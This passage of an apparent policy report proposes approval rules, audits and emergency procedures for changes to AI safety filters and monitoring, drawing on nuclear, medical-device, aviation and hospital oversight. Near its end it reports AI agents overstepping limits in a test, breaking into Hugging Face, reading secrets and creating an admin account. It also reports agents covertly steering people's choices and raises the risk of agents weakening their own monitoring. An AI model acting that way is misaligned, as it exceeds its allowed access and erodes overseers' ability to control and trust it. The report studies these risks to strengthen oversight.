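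The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from adopting better tools because they may need a licence amendment to use them. This complaint would be stronger for AI developers, whose tests go out of date much faster. But a regulator that approves a company's process instead of its methods has to trust the company more, so it has more reason to check the company's work later. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version of the proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

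The NRC may find those later checks difficult. It is losing staff unusually fast, and one of its commissioners told a congressional hearing in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A regulator short of experts has more reason to let companies sort their own changes, but also more trouble catching the ones they sort badly.

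### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers obtain approval for some changes before they make them. Congress gave this arrangement a basis in law in 2022. A manufacturer that expects to keep improving its software can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts for devices that use AI:

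- a description of the changes the manufacturer plans to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their likely effects

For example, a company might plan to retrain software that reads chest scans so that it also works with a new brand of scanner. The plan would state how accurate the retrained software must be and which images it must be tested on. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the change without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

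According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all devices makes the plan part of the device's authorisation and says it should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The ordinary rules on new applications still apply to any change outside the plan. The final guidance on AI devices includes a flowchart and examples to help manufacturers tell when they need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

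Regulators and companies can still disagree about what belongs in a plan. In the 2024 draft, the FDA used a change to hospital alarms for irregular heartbeats as an example of one unsuitable for a plan. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) objected that the change, as described, seemed unlikely to introduce a new risk. This dispute usefully arose before anyone had made the change. In AI, outsiders have mostly argued about changes that a developer had already made.

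A plan for a biology filter could let the developer retrain the filter or move its threshold without new outside approval, as long as the filter still catches at least 90% of 2,000 dangerous requests. An outside assessor would write the requests and keep them secret so that nobody could train the filter on them. The developer would then try each new version on 1% of its users for a week and restore the old one if monitoring showed more misuse. A drop from 95% to 92% of requests caught would need no new outside approval, but a drop to 85% would.

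Such a plan would become outdated faster than one for a medical scanner. People looking for dangerous help invent new ways past a filter, a problem the scanner's software doesn't face. A stronger model behind the same filter would also make each missed request more dangerous. The plan should therefore expire after perhaps six months, or as soon as the developer changes the underlying model.

### Aviation

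The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, they are called authorised representatives. According to a congressional investigation's definition, quoted by AirInsight, they have special permission to represent the FAA's interests and to check on its behalf that systems and designs meet its requirements.

Delegation gives the regulator access to engineers who know the aircraft. It needs them because the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. But Boeing pays these engineers and makes decisions about their careers, even though they are supposed to protect the public from its mistakes. An internal safety owner at an AI developer is in much the same position.

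### The Boeing 737 MAX

The arrangement failed when Boeing updated its 737. The 737 MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that automatically pushed the nose down. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, MCAS acted on one sensor's reading, although the aircraft had two sensors.

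In 2016, while the FAA was still assessing the aircraft, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. The revised software could also operate at low speeds, and could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of about 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents describing this revision. Key FAA certification engineers didn't know about it, although the agency's flight-test staff did.

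Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots couldn't recover control of either plane, and the crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have drawn more attention from the FAA. It also assumed that pilots would cope with a malfunction, though most didn't know the software existed. One Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise and respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines. HeraldNet's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures* reports that four authorised representatives knew about the slow response, and that investigators found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Another representative raised concerns in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly,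 but Business Jet Traveler reports that the concerns stayed inside Boeing and didn't lead to adequate design changes.

Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor feature. Airlines were buying Airbus's new A320neo, and Boeing was promising that pilots of older 737s would need little extra training. Calling attention to new flight-control software could have broken that promise.

The FAA itself certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017, so it held a full approval right and could have refused. But it relied on work that Boeing's employees had checked, and it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. AI regulators could end up in the same position if they approve models based on tests that developers design, run and summarise.

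Delegation was only part of the problem. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) relays the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Those managers could still have given in to Boeing if the FAA had done all the checking itself. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* also reports the inspector general's finding that FAA guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. The MAX was the twelfth variation on a design first certified in 1967, so it was easy to treat unfamiliar software as one more small revision.

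### Pressure on delegated employees

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of participating authorised representatives reported undue pressure. After the crashes, the inspector general concluded that Boeing's delegation arrangements still did not make these employees independent enough. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

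In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms, through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The main changes were these:

- The FAA must approve each new employee to whom a manufacturer gives delegated work.
- Managers who interfere with that work can face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.
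- For critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related findings.

The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide who is furloughed. An AI developer that wanted its safety reviewers to act for a regulator would therefore have to protect their salaries and jobs as well as their reporting line.

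### What AI developers lack

All of these arrangements depend on an agreed baseline, a measurable margin, honest classification by the company, and inspection afterwards. AI developers have parts of the first two and very little of the other two.

A developer's published reports could serve as a baseline for judging changes, but they are often too vague. A nuclear operator can compare a new pump with the pump described in its safety report. An engineer who wants to relax an AI system's filter can make a similar comparison only if the report gives the filter's settings and its catch rate on a named test.

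Developers can measure a catch rate, but not the chance that a missed request leads to a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and they have decades of operating records. Nobody has comparable records of attacks planned with AI. A workable margin for AI would therefore have to use quantities staff can observe, such as missed requests, the number of people with access, and the time needed to restore an old setting.

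The weakest point of this system is its reliance on honest classification. Boeing avoided scrutiny of MCAS by not calling it safety-critical, and an AI developer could avoid approval just as easily by calling a change that loosens a safety setting a bug fix. Its staff could do so in good faith, given how much people's roles influence their judgement. Nuclear operators face the same temptation, but they must explain their classification in writing, and an inspector may read the explanation. AI developers could adopt that rule immediately. They could also have two people, only one of whom works on the product, classify each change separately, and use the stricter classification when the two disagree.

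No public inspector routinely reads an AI developer's record of filter changes. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could cover those records, but only if the developer keeps them.

### A change screen built from four questions

The questions below illustrate one way to decide who must approve a change. No company or law uses this screen, and reasonable people could set different thresholds. A change needs no approval by default, and it needs more approvers as the answers become more worrying.

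1. *Does the change loosen a safeguard?* If tests show that it doesn't, the internal safety owner's consent is enough. If nobody has tested it, the answer is yes. When a loosening change affects customers, the release owner must consent too.
2. *How severe is the harm that the safeguard prevents?* The line here is the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Above that line, an outside assessor must confirm the measurements.
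3. *Could staff reverse the change before harm occurs?* If they couldn't, and the harm is severe, the regulator must consent. For lesser harms, the developer should try the change on a few users first.
4. *Does the change stay within limits already approved?* If it does, the outside assessor and the regulator don't need to consent again. The limits count only if everybody whose consent the change would otherwise need has agreed to them.

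Few regulators have the kind of power described in the third question. Until they do, a safety committee of the developer's board would have to take the regulator's place. The committee would be a weaker check because it is part of the company or its parent.

The third question is easy to answer wrongly, because restoring a filter's old threshold doesn't take back the responses that the looser one let through. The answer depends on whether the developer can notice the problem and restore the old setting before the damage becomes permanent. For a dangerous response, that may happen as soon as the user reads it, even if an attack that uses it is a year away. OpenAI took about three days to make its first correction to the flattering version of GPT-4o, which would have been far too slow for a biology filter.

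The table shows the results of applying the screen to the six sample changes, assuming an approved minimum of 90% for the biology filter. Changes (c) and (d) have two cases each because their results depend heavily on their limits.

| Change | Loosens a safeguard? | Severe harm? | Reversible in time? | Within approved limits? | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Biology filter relaxed from 95% to 85% | Yes | Yes | No | No | Safety owner, release owner, outside assessor, regulator |
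| (b) System prompt edited to sound warmer | Unknown, so yes | Usually not | Usually | Yes, if standard tests show no fall in refusals | Safety owner, release owner |
| (c) New tier with fewer cybersecurity refusals | Yes | Yes | No | No | Safety owner, release owner, outside assessor, regulator |
| (c) One more customer in an approved tier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the customer passes the agreed checks | Safety owner, release owner |
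| (d) Classifiers off for a test under an approved plan | Yes | Yes | Only if containment holds | Yes | Safety owner |
| (d) The same test without a plan | Yes | Yes | Only if containment holds | No | Safety owner, outside assessor, regulator |
| (e) Filter tightened after an incident | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Safety owner |
| (f) Published risk threshold raised | Yes | Yes | No | No | Safety owner, outside assessor, regulator |

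If the change in (a) lowered the filter only to 92%, it would stay within the approved limit and need two signatures instead of four. This would give a developer good reason to look for ways to help scientists while keeping the filter at 90% or above, such as a separate access tier or a more accurate classifier.

The prompt edit in (b) is the hardest to screen, because standard tests cover only the problems someone has thought of. The GPT-4o update could have passed the screen. The safety owner should therefore be free to reject a prompt edit when testers are uneasy, even if every measured result is within limits.

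In (e), the release owner has no power to delay the change but should hear about it early enough to warn customers.

The change in (f) can never fall within approved limits, because it changes those limits. An outside assessor can't measure whether a threshold is morally right, but it could work out how many of the developer's decisions from the past year would have gone differently under the new text. For example, before approving a higher threshold, the regulator might learn that five of the last eight changes that loosened safety settings would have avoided review under it.

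### How much work the screen saves, and what it can miss

Suppose each developer makes 1,000 changes a year, ten of which need the consent of all four approvers, and each review takes six staff days. A regulator responsible for five developers would need fewer than two full-time reviewers for those changes, compared with about 120 to review every change.

These savings disappear if the sorting is poor. If staff wrongly keep just 1% of the other 990 changes from the regulator, it will miss about ten a year and see only half of the changes it is meant to stop. Its own records would not show the missing half, so it could find them only by inspecting changes that nobody had sent to it.

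### How each side would alter it

Supporters of company discretion would probably keep the four questions but let the developer answer them and set the limits. They might also raise the threshold for severe harm to the much higher one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In (a), (c) and (f), they would replace the regulator's consent with a published explanation. They could argue that fear of blame makes officials too cautious. They could also cite the NRC's proposal, in which a regulator with decades of experience would let operators do more of the sorting. But the NRC would still approve each operator's process beforehand, and no regulator does this for AI developers.

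People who favour prior approval would have the regulator write the limits and choose the tests. They might add a waiting period for changes within the limits, so that an official could object to a series of small steps. They could require notice of each new customer in (c) and, in (d), have an outsider inspect the containment before staff switch anything off. They would point to MCAS, where the manufacturer's own classification kept the regulator from looking closely at the most dangerous part of the aircraft. This approach would need more officials. If the regulator reviewed one change in ten instead of one in a hundred, it would need about twelve reviewers for the same five developers.

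Much of this disagreement is about how often developers would sort their changes wrongly. A regulator or outside assessor could measure this by re-sorting a few hundred past changes from a developer's logs without seeing how the developer had sorted them. If the results nearly always matched, the case for letting developers do the sorting would be much stronger. If the developer had repeatedly chosen the easier approval route for changes that made money, the regulator would have good grounds to do the sorting itself.

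## How many approvers to require and how to measure them

Under the change screen, relaxing the biology filter from 95% to 85% needs four parties' consent. Each additional approver might catch a mistake, but might also block a good change, and each approval takes time. The value of adding an approver depends on how often each one is wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same changes.

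### Requiring every approval or any one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if both of two reviewers approve it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, even if the other reviewer rejects the project.

Suppose two reviewers judge a project independently, and each approves it with probability p. A hierarchy requires both approvals, so it approves the project with probability p². A polyarchy requires only one, so it approves the project if the first reviewer accepts it, or if the first rejects it and the second accepts it. That probability is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p), which is higher than the hierarchy's by 2p(1 − p) for good and bad projects alike. Requiring every reviewer's approval therefore lets through fewer bad changes than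 requiring only one, but it also blocks more good ones.

In the working-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) point out that the two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree. The choice between them therefore depends on whether projects with split reviews are worth doing on average.

One approval out of two is usually not enough for a change that loosens an important safeguard. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each approves 90% of good changes and 20% of harmful ones. They will split on 18% of good changes (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 32% of harmful ones (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If 90% of proposals are good and worth $1 million each, and each harmful one carries an expected loss of $100 million, approving the split cases gains an average of $162,000 per proposal and loses an average of $3.2 million.

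When a change would tighten safety settings, wrongly refusing it is worse than wrongly approving it. An unnecessary tightening annoys users until somebody undoes it, but refusing a necessary one leaves people exposed. At the same error rates, requiring both approvals would block 19% of necessary tightening (1 − 0.9²), while accepting either would block only 1% (0.1²). However, accepting either would let through 36% of unnecessary tightening (1 − 0.8²), compared with 4% if both were required.

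Loosening a safety setting should require every approver's consent, while any one approver should be able to tighten it. These are the same rule, because both mean that a setting stays loose only while all the approvers accept it. Sah and Stiglitz prove a general version, in which requiring every approval is equivalent to giving each reviewer a veto.

The rule is also biased toward tighter filters, because one nervous approver can quickly tighten a filter, but all the approvers must agree to loosen it again. A developer could let its board's safety committee overrule an approver who keeps a filter tight without evidence that this is needed.

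### How much a second approver adds

If each insider misses 20% of harmful changes and wrongly blocks 10% of good ones, requiring approval from two insiders who judge independently cuts the share of harmful changes that get through to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). It also raises the share of good changes blocked to 19%, because both insiders approve a good change only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

But the second insider may read the first one's conclusion and trust it. If this happens half the time, the pair is no better than one person in those cases, missing 20% of harmful changes and blocking 10% of good ones. In the other half, the two judge independently, missing 4% and blocking 19%. On average, they block 14.5% of good changes and miss 12% of harmful ones, three times as many as they would miss if they always judged independently.

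An independent outsider who knows the system less well might miss 30% of harmful changes and block 10% of good ones. If this outsider replaces the second insider, the pair misses 6% of harmful changes (0.2 × 0.3) and blocks 19% of good ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The new pair misses half as many harmful changes as the two insiders did, even though the outsider is the weaker judge. Even an outsider who missed 60% of harmful changes would do as well as the colleague who copies half the time. A colleague who copied only one time in eight would do as well as the outsider who misses 30%.

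A committee can approve a change without requiring all its reviewers to agree. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also studied how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. If two out of three independent insiders had to approve, a harmful change would get through when at least two missed it, which happens 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). By the same calculation, 2.8% of good changes would be wrongly blocked. The committee would make fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single insider, but it would take three people's time and let through more harmful changes than two independent insiders who must both agree. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually inefficient.

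### Mistakes that everyone makes together

Approvers can make the same mistake without copying or even speaking to each other, for example if they rely on the same misleading test. Insiders also share deadlines and a stake in the launch, which can lead them to the same errors.

Suppose that for 10% of harmful changes the developer's evidence looks so reassuring that everyone who relies on it approves. If each insider misses 20% of harmful changes overall, each must miss about 11% of the remaining ones. Two insiders would then both miss 11.1% of all harmful changes (10% plus 90% of 0.11²), and three would all miss 10.1%. Adding more insiders would never bring the figure below 10%.

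In that situation, adding a new test helps more than adding another approver. An outsider who reads only the developer's results would be misled by the same 10%, so the 6% figure in the earlier example applies only if the outsider brings separate evidence. The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX failed in much the same way.

### When the outsider stops being worth it

To include the cost of delay, suppose there are 100 proposals to loosen safety settings. Ninety are good and worth $1 million each, and ten are harmful, with an expected loss of either $10 million or $100 million each. For the changes that go ahead, the table shows the value of the good ones minus the expected losses from the harmful ones, before subtracting any cost of delay.

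| Who must approve | Harmful changes missed | Good changes blocked | Value if each harmful change loses $10 million | Value if each loses $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 20% | 10% | $61 million | −$119 million |
| Two insiders, one copying half the time | 12% | 14.5% | $65 million | −$43 million |
| Two independent insiders | 4% | 19% | $69 million | $33 million |
| One insider and an independent outsider | 6% | 19% | $67 million | $13 million |
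| Two of three independent insiders | 10.4% | 2.8% | $77 million | −$17 million |

If each bad change that goes ahead costs $10 million, adding the outsider to a single insider gains about $6 million. The extra catches save $14 million (14% of ten bad changes at $10 million each), while the extra refusals cost $8.1 million (9% of 90 good changes at $1 million each). About 73 good changes still go ahead, so if each day that a good change waits for the outsider costs $10,000, each day of review costs about $730,000 in total. The outsider is then worth adding if the review takes less than about eight days. If the developer could instead use the colleague who copies half the time and needs no extra days, the outsider would have to finish in under three days to be the better choice.

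Adding the outsider isn't worthwhile if each harmful change causes a loss of less than about $5.8 million. Even with an instant review, the extra refusals would cost more than catching the extra harmful changes would save.

With a $100 million loss, refusing every loosening change is better than relying on a single insider to review them. Adding the outsider makes reviewing the 100 proposals better than refusing them all, as long as the review takes less than about 18 days.

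These figures support keeping outside assessors for safeguards against severe harm, as the change screen does. At $100 million, a majority of three independent insiders loses money, while an insider with an outsider does not. At $10 million, that majority is the best arrangement in the table because it blocks so few good changes, which shows a weakness of requiring unanimity. However, it is difficult to find three insiders who really are independent.

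### Reviewers who count on each other

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers judge a change the same way whether or not someone else will check it. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers who must both approve a project set a lower bar than reviewers who can each approve it alone, because each knows that the other will review it too.

It is sensible for reviewers to be somewhat less strict when there are two of them, because two strict reviewers would block too many good changes. But they can easily relax too much. If each insider missed 45% of harmful changes instead of 20% because a colleague would also be looking, the pair would miss about 20% (0.45 × 0.45), the same as one careful reviewer working alone.

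### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check some medicines before giving them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded each check as it happened, and a reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose compared it with the patient's records to find errors.

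The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked more than 93% of these, but only 36 checks, or 1% of the required total, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was *primed*, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. For example, the first nurse might ask, "This is 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

Double-checking made no significant difference to errors where the hospital required it. The odds ratio was 0.89 (1 means no difference), with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit or a modest harm. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

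A second check was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. Errors were less likely for those 416 doses (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided that a dose needs it. But the double-checks weren't assigned at random, so the difference may instead come from which nurses and doses were involved.

Westbrook and colleagues found too few independent checks to learn whether independence helps, and they studied a single hospital. Other research hasn't settled the question. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed thirteen studies of varying quality, ten of them observational. They found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm, partly because most of the comparative studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent.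 However, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses.

An AI developer can easily reproduce the primed check by putting the safety owner's approval at the top of the form that goes to the outside assessor, who then starts from a conclusion instead of the evidence. Nobody could tell from the two signatures whether this had happened. The software could hide each approver's decision until the others have recorded theirs. Approvers could still discuss a disagreement afterwards, with their original judgements on file.

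### Outside approval of software changes

Many software companies require a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve changes before engineers deploy them. For its 2019 report, *Accelerate State of DevOps*, DORA, a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people in the industry about their practices and results. Those whose organisations required this kind of formal approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

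That figure is less damning than it sounds because it partly reflects how fast teams release changes. DORA scored performance on how often teams released changes, how long a change took, how quickly the team restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. A week-long review lowers the score on the first two measures even if it catches every mistake. More importantly, DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

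According to DORA, slow approval encourages engineers to save up changes and release them together. Large batches are harder to understand and do more damage when they fail. The GPT-4o update caused trouble partly because it combined several changes. A developer that required four signatures for everything might get fewer, bigger and riskier updates.

The survey relied on people's reports about their own organisations at a single point in time. Companies may have added approvals in response to earlier failures. DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and personal networks, which favoured teams already familiar with the methods it recommends.

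The survey also measured something different from outside assessment of AI. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, an "external body" can be a board or a manager, so it may be outside the team but still inside the company. A failed change is one that degrades the service and needs a repair. A filter change that let a terrorist obtain working instructions would count as a success, because it wouldn't break the website.

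The results are still evidence against long chains of approval for ordinary changes. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's work during development and that automated tests catch faults early. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* notes that a colleague's approval can satisfy a common regulatory rule that someone other than the author must approve a change. In the 2019 survey, people who clearly understood their approval process were also 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, the top group. Even a change that needs four signatures will probably go better if the engineer knows from the start who must sign, what evidence they want and when they will answer.

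### Planting flawed proposals

All of these calculations depend on catch rates that developers rarely know. Counting refusals doesn't help, because an approver who refuses 5% of changes may be catching every harmful one or refusing the wrong ones. A developer can measure a catch rate by planting proposals whose flaws it already knows:

1. Someone outside the approval process, such as an internal auditor, writes proposals that look genuine but contain a serious flaw. One might report a good catch rate for a new filter, but on test questions that staff had used to train it.
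2. The auditor adds them to the normal queue, along with some planted proposals that are sound.
3. The approvers judge them as usual, without knowing which are real.
4. The share of flawed proposals that they refuse is the catch rate. The share of sound ones that they refuse is the rate of wrongful blocking.
5. The auditor then reveals the planted proposals and explains the flaws.

The sound proposals are needed to identify an approver who reaches a perfect catch rate by refusing everything. The developer must also make sure that a planted proposal can't take effect if someone approves it, for example by leaving its fingerprint off the list of approved fingerprints that the developer's servers check.

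Other industries already test people on cases where the tester knows the right answer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, describes how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. The random rechecks in Gujarat worked on a similar principle.

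The auditor can also use planted proposals to measure how often approvers make the same mistakes. Suppose two approvers each miss 20 out of 100 flawed proposals. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about four. If they both miss 12, they do no better than the pair in which one insider copies the other half the time. The auditor can then repeat the test with the approvers working separately. If the overlap shrinks, they were influencing each other. Otherwise, they probably share evidence or assumptions, and hiding their decisions from each other won't help.

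Small tests measure an approver's catch rate only roughly. An approver who catches 40 of 50 flawed proposals has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could easily be from 67% to 89%. If the approver catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%. A safety owner who reviews 1,000 changes a year could also review 50 planted ones without much extra work. A regulator who sees ten a year couldn't, and would soon guess that most of the proposals were fake. Regulators and outside assessors would need separate exercises. They would know these were tests and would probably take more care than usual.

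A single average can hide weaknesses. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff correctly handled a median of six of the eight planted errors and hazards, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy and only 60% noticed that a patient's wristband didn't match the name on the record. An AI developer should likewise report separate catch rates for different flaws, such as misleading tests and changes that loosen safety settings but are labelled as bug fixes, though these rates won't cover flaws that nobody thought to plant.

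### Proposals that AI agents prepare

Changes are increasingly proposed by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Pistillo and colleagues examine how far developers are handing these agents their work, the review of that work and finally the decisions. Their report is from Apollo, which sells evaluations and monitoring to these companies and could benefit from the additional outside scrutiny it recommends, but the figures come largely from the developers.

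People review very little of what the agents do. According to the report, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review around 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, people review no more than about one in a million of all records. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding records go to people for review.

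A small share isn't necessarily a problem, because most of this activity is ordinary coding and 50 carefully chosen records could include the worst cases. But the choice depends on automated filters and summaries, and Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review. Automated monitors can also share blind spots with the agents they watch. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures in real agent records, but it knows of no published test of the people who review what the monitors pass on. It proposes planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that get past both the monitors and the people.

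People still make the most important decisions about releasing models, according to the public sources in Apollo's report. But an approver who receives a finished proposal from an agent, along with the agent's tests and its summary of the risks, may have little basis for refusing it. In one trial cited in the report, people's AI agents were secretly told to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests.

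Experience may not protect an approver from being misled. The Transmitter, a science news site, describes a study of 50 professionals reading mammograms. The six most skilled readers got worse at spotting difficult cancers when a computer helped them. In another experiment, estate agents relied on a manipulated asking price as heavily as students did, but the agents mostly denied it.

Approvers can protect their judgement by looking at the raw test results and writing down a provisional decision before they read the agent's recommendation. Someone should also run at least one important test without that agent, because a proposal, test and review from the same model amount to little more than one opinion. Apollo suggests reporting how often people override flawed proposals that the company has planted among the agents' real ones. The trial's 86% could in principle fall much lower, and this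 measure would show whether it had.

Apollo also lists decisions that a government could ask developers to reserve for people:

- starting a costly training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside the company or to the public
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- continuing development from a particular version of a model
- approving, delaying or pausing work on safety grounds
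- retiring or replacing a model

Of the decisions reserved for people, weakening oversight is the most directly relevant to safety settings. An agent that could approve less monitoring of itself or other agents could remove the evidence people need to judge its later proposals. The reserved list should therefore cover every loosening of monitoring, including changes that seem routine, such as cutting a log's storage time. If any one approver can tighten a setting, an automated monitor can reasonably be one of the approvers for tightening, provided that people can undo its mistakes.

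Pressure to shorten such a list will grow as agents get faster. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so each human approval holds up far more work than it used to. The company has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but by November 2026 it hadn't specified which ones.

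## Emergency changes and safeguards switched off for testing

Waiting for approval can be dangerous. If people are using a new jailbreak to get past a biology filter, more of them get through every hour that staff spend collecting signatures. Ordinary approval also works badly for tests that require staff to switch safeguards off. The people running such a test may not think of this as a change that needs approval. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind.

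### Tightening first and asking afterwards

If any one approver can tighten a setting, a developer can let the person on call act immediately and have the others review the decision later:

1. The person on call tightens the setting, using a list of steps that the safety owner approved in advance. These might include blocking requests at a lower score, restoring the previous version or stopping a test.
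2. Within an hour, that person tells the safety owner, the release owner and anyone else whose consent the setting normally needs.
3. Within 72 hours, the safety owner confirms or rejects the change.
4. A confirmed change becomes the new approved setting. Otherwise it lapses and the old setting returns.

When an emergency change that tightened a safeguard lapses, the safeguard returns to its old, looser setting. If the safety owner is ill and nobody answers, an automatic lapse would bring back the weakness that caused the emergency. For safeguards against severe harm, a missed deadline should therefore leave the tighter setting in place and send the decision to the board's safety committee. For lesser harms, the change can lapse.

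Staff can easily forget an emergency setting that has no deadline. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10,000 questions a day, and tightening it in an emergency triples that number. The tighter setting blocks an extra 60,000 harmless questions if it lasts three days, and about 3.6 million if staff forget it for six months.

The table follows an invented emergency from start to finish.

| Time | What happens |
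|---|---|
| Saturday, 02:10 | A monitor detects a jailbreak that gets past the biology filter |
| Saturday, 02:25 | The engineer on call makes the filter stricter |
| Saturday, 02:30 | The engineer tells the safety owner, the release owner and the outside assessor |
| Saturday, 09:00 | The release owner finds that the filter is blocking a hospital supplier, and the two owners move the supplier to an access tier that already has approval |
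| Monday, 16:00 | Engineers finish a classifier that recognises the jailbreak and wrongly blocks no more questions than the old one |
| Monday, 20:25 | Tests show that the classifier meets the approved minimum, so the two owners approve it and end the emergency setting, six hours before the deadline |

An engineer who expects blame for a false alarm will hesitate to stop a test at 02:25. Suppose stopping a test for a day costs $100,000 and an escape would cost $20 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.5%, so a sensible engineer will often stop tests that would have turned out harmless. The developer should expect these false alarms and not blame anyone for them.

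After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI adopted a similar rule for the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning. These alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account on an internal system. A pause half an hour after the alert, at 12:33, would have come before all three. But responders didn't know at first that the alert came from a cyber evaluation, so they would have had to work out what to pause. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by type, which should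 make this quicker.

### Loosening in an emergency

A strict filter can also cause an emergency, for example by refusing doctors' questions about a chemical after a leak. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a less dramatic case, in which investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with their work. OpenAI let them use the model without those classifiers, and METR calls this exemption crucial to its work. The risk was small because the exemption covered three investigators who worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

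Loosening a safety setting in an emergency needs a stricter rule than tightening one, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer. People who want a looser filter for other reasons can also claim urgency, particularly when a rival has just launched a product. An attacker might invent an emergency and phone the engineer on call.

No single person should be able to loosen a safeguard against severe harm. The safety owner and someone outside the product team should both approve the change beforehand. The change should apply only to named users, leave monitoring on and end automatically within hours. Any extension should need approval from the same two people.

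Suppose a chemical plant leaks at 14:00. By 14:20, a poison centre has reported that the filter is blocking its questions. At 14:50, the safety owner and a member of the board's safety committee agree to relax the filter for 40 accounts that the developer has already verified. The change takes effect at 15:00, and the software restores the old filter at 21:00 unless both people have agreed to extend the change.

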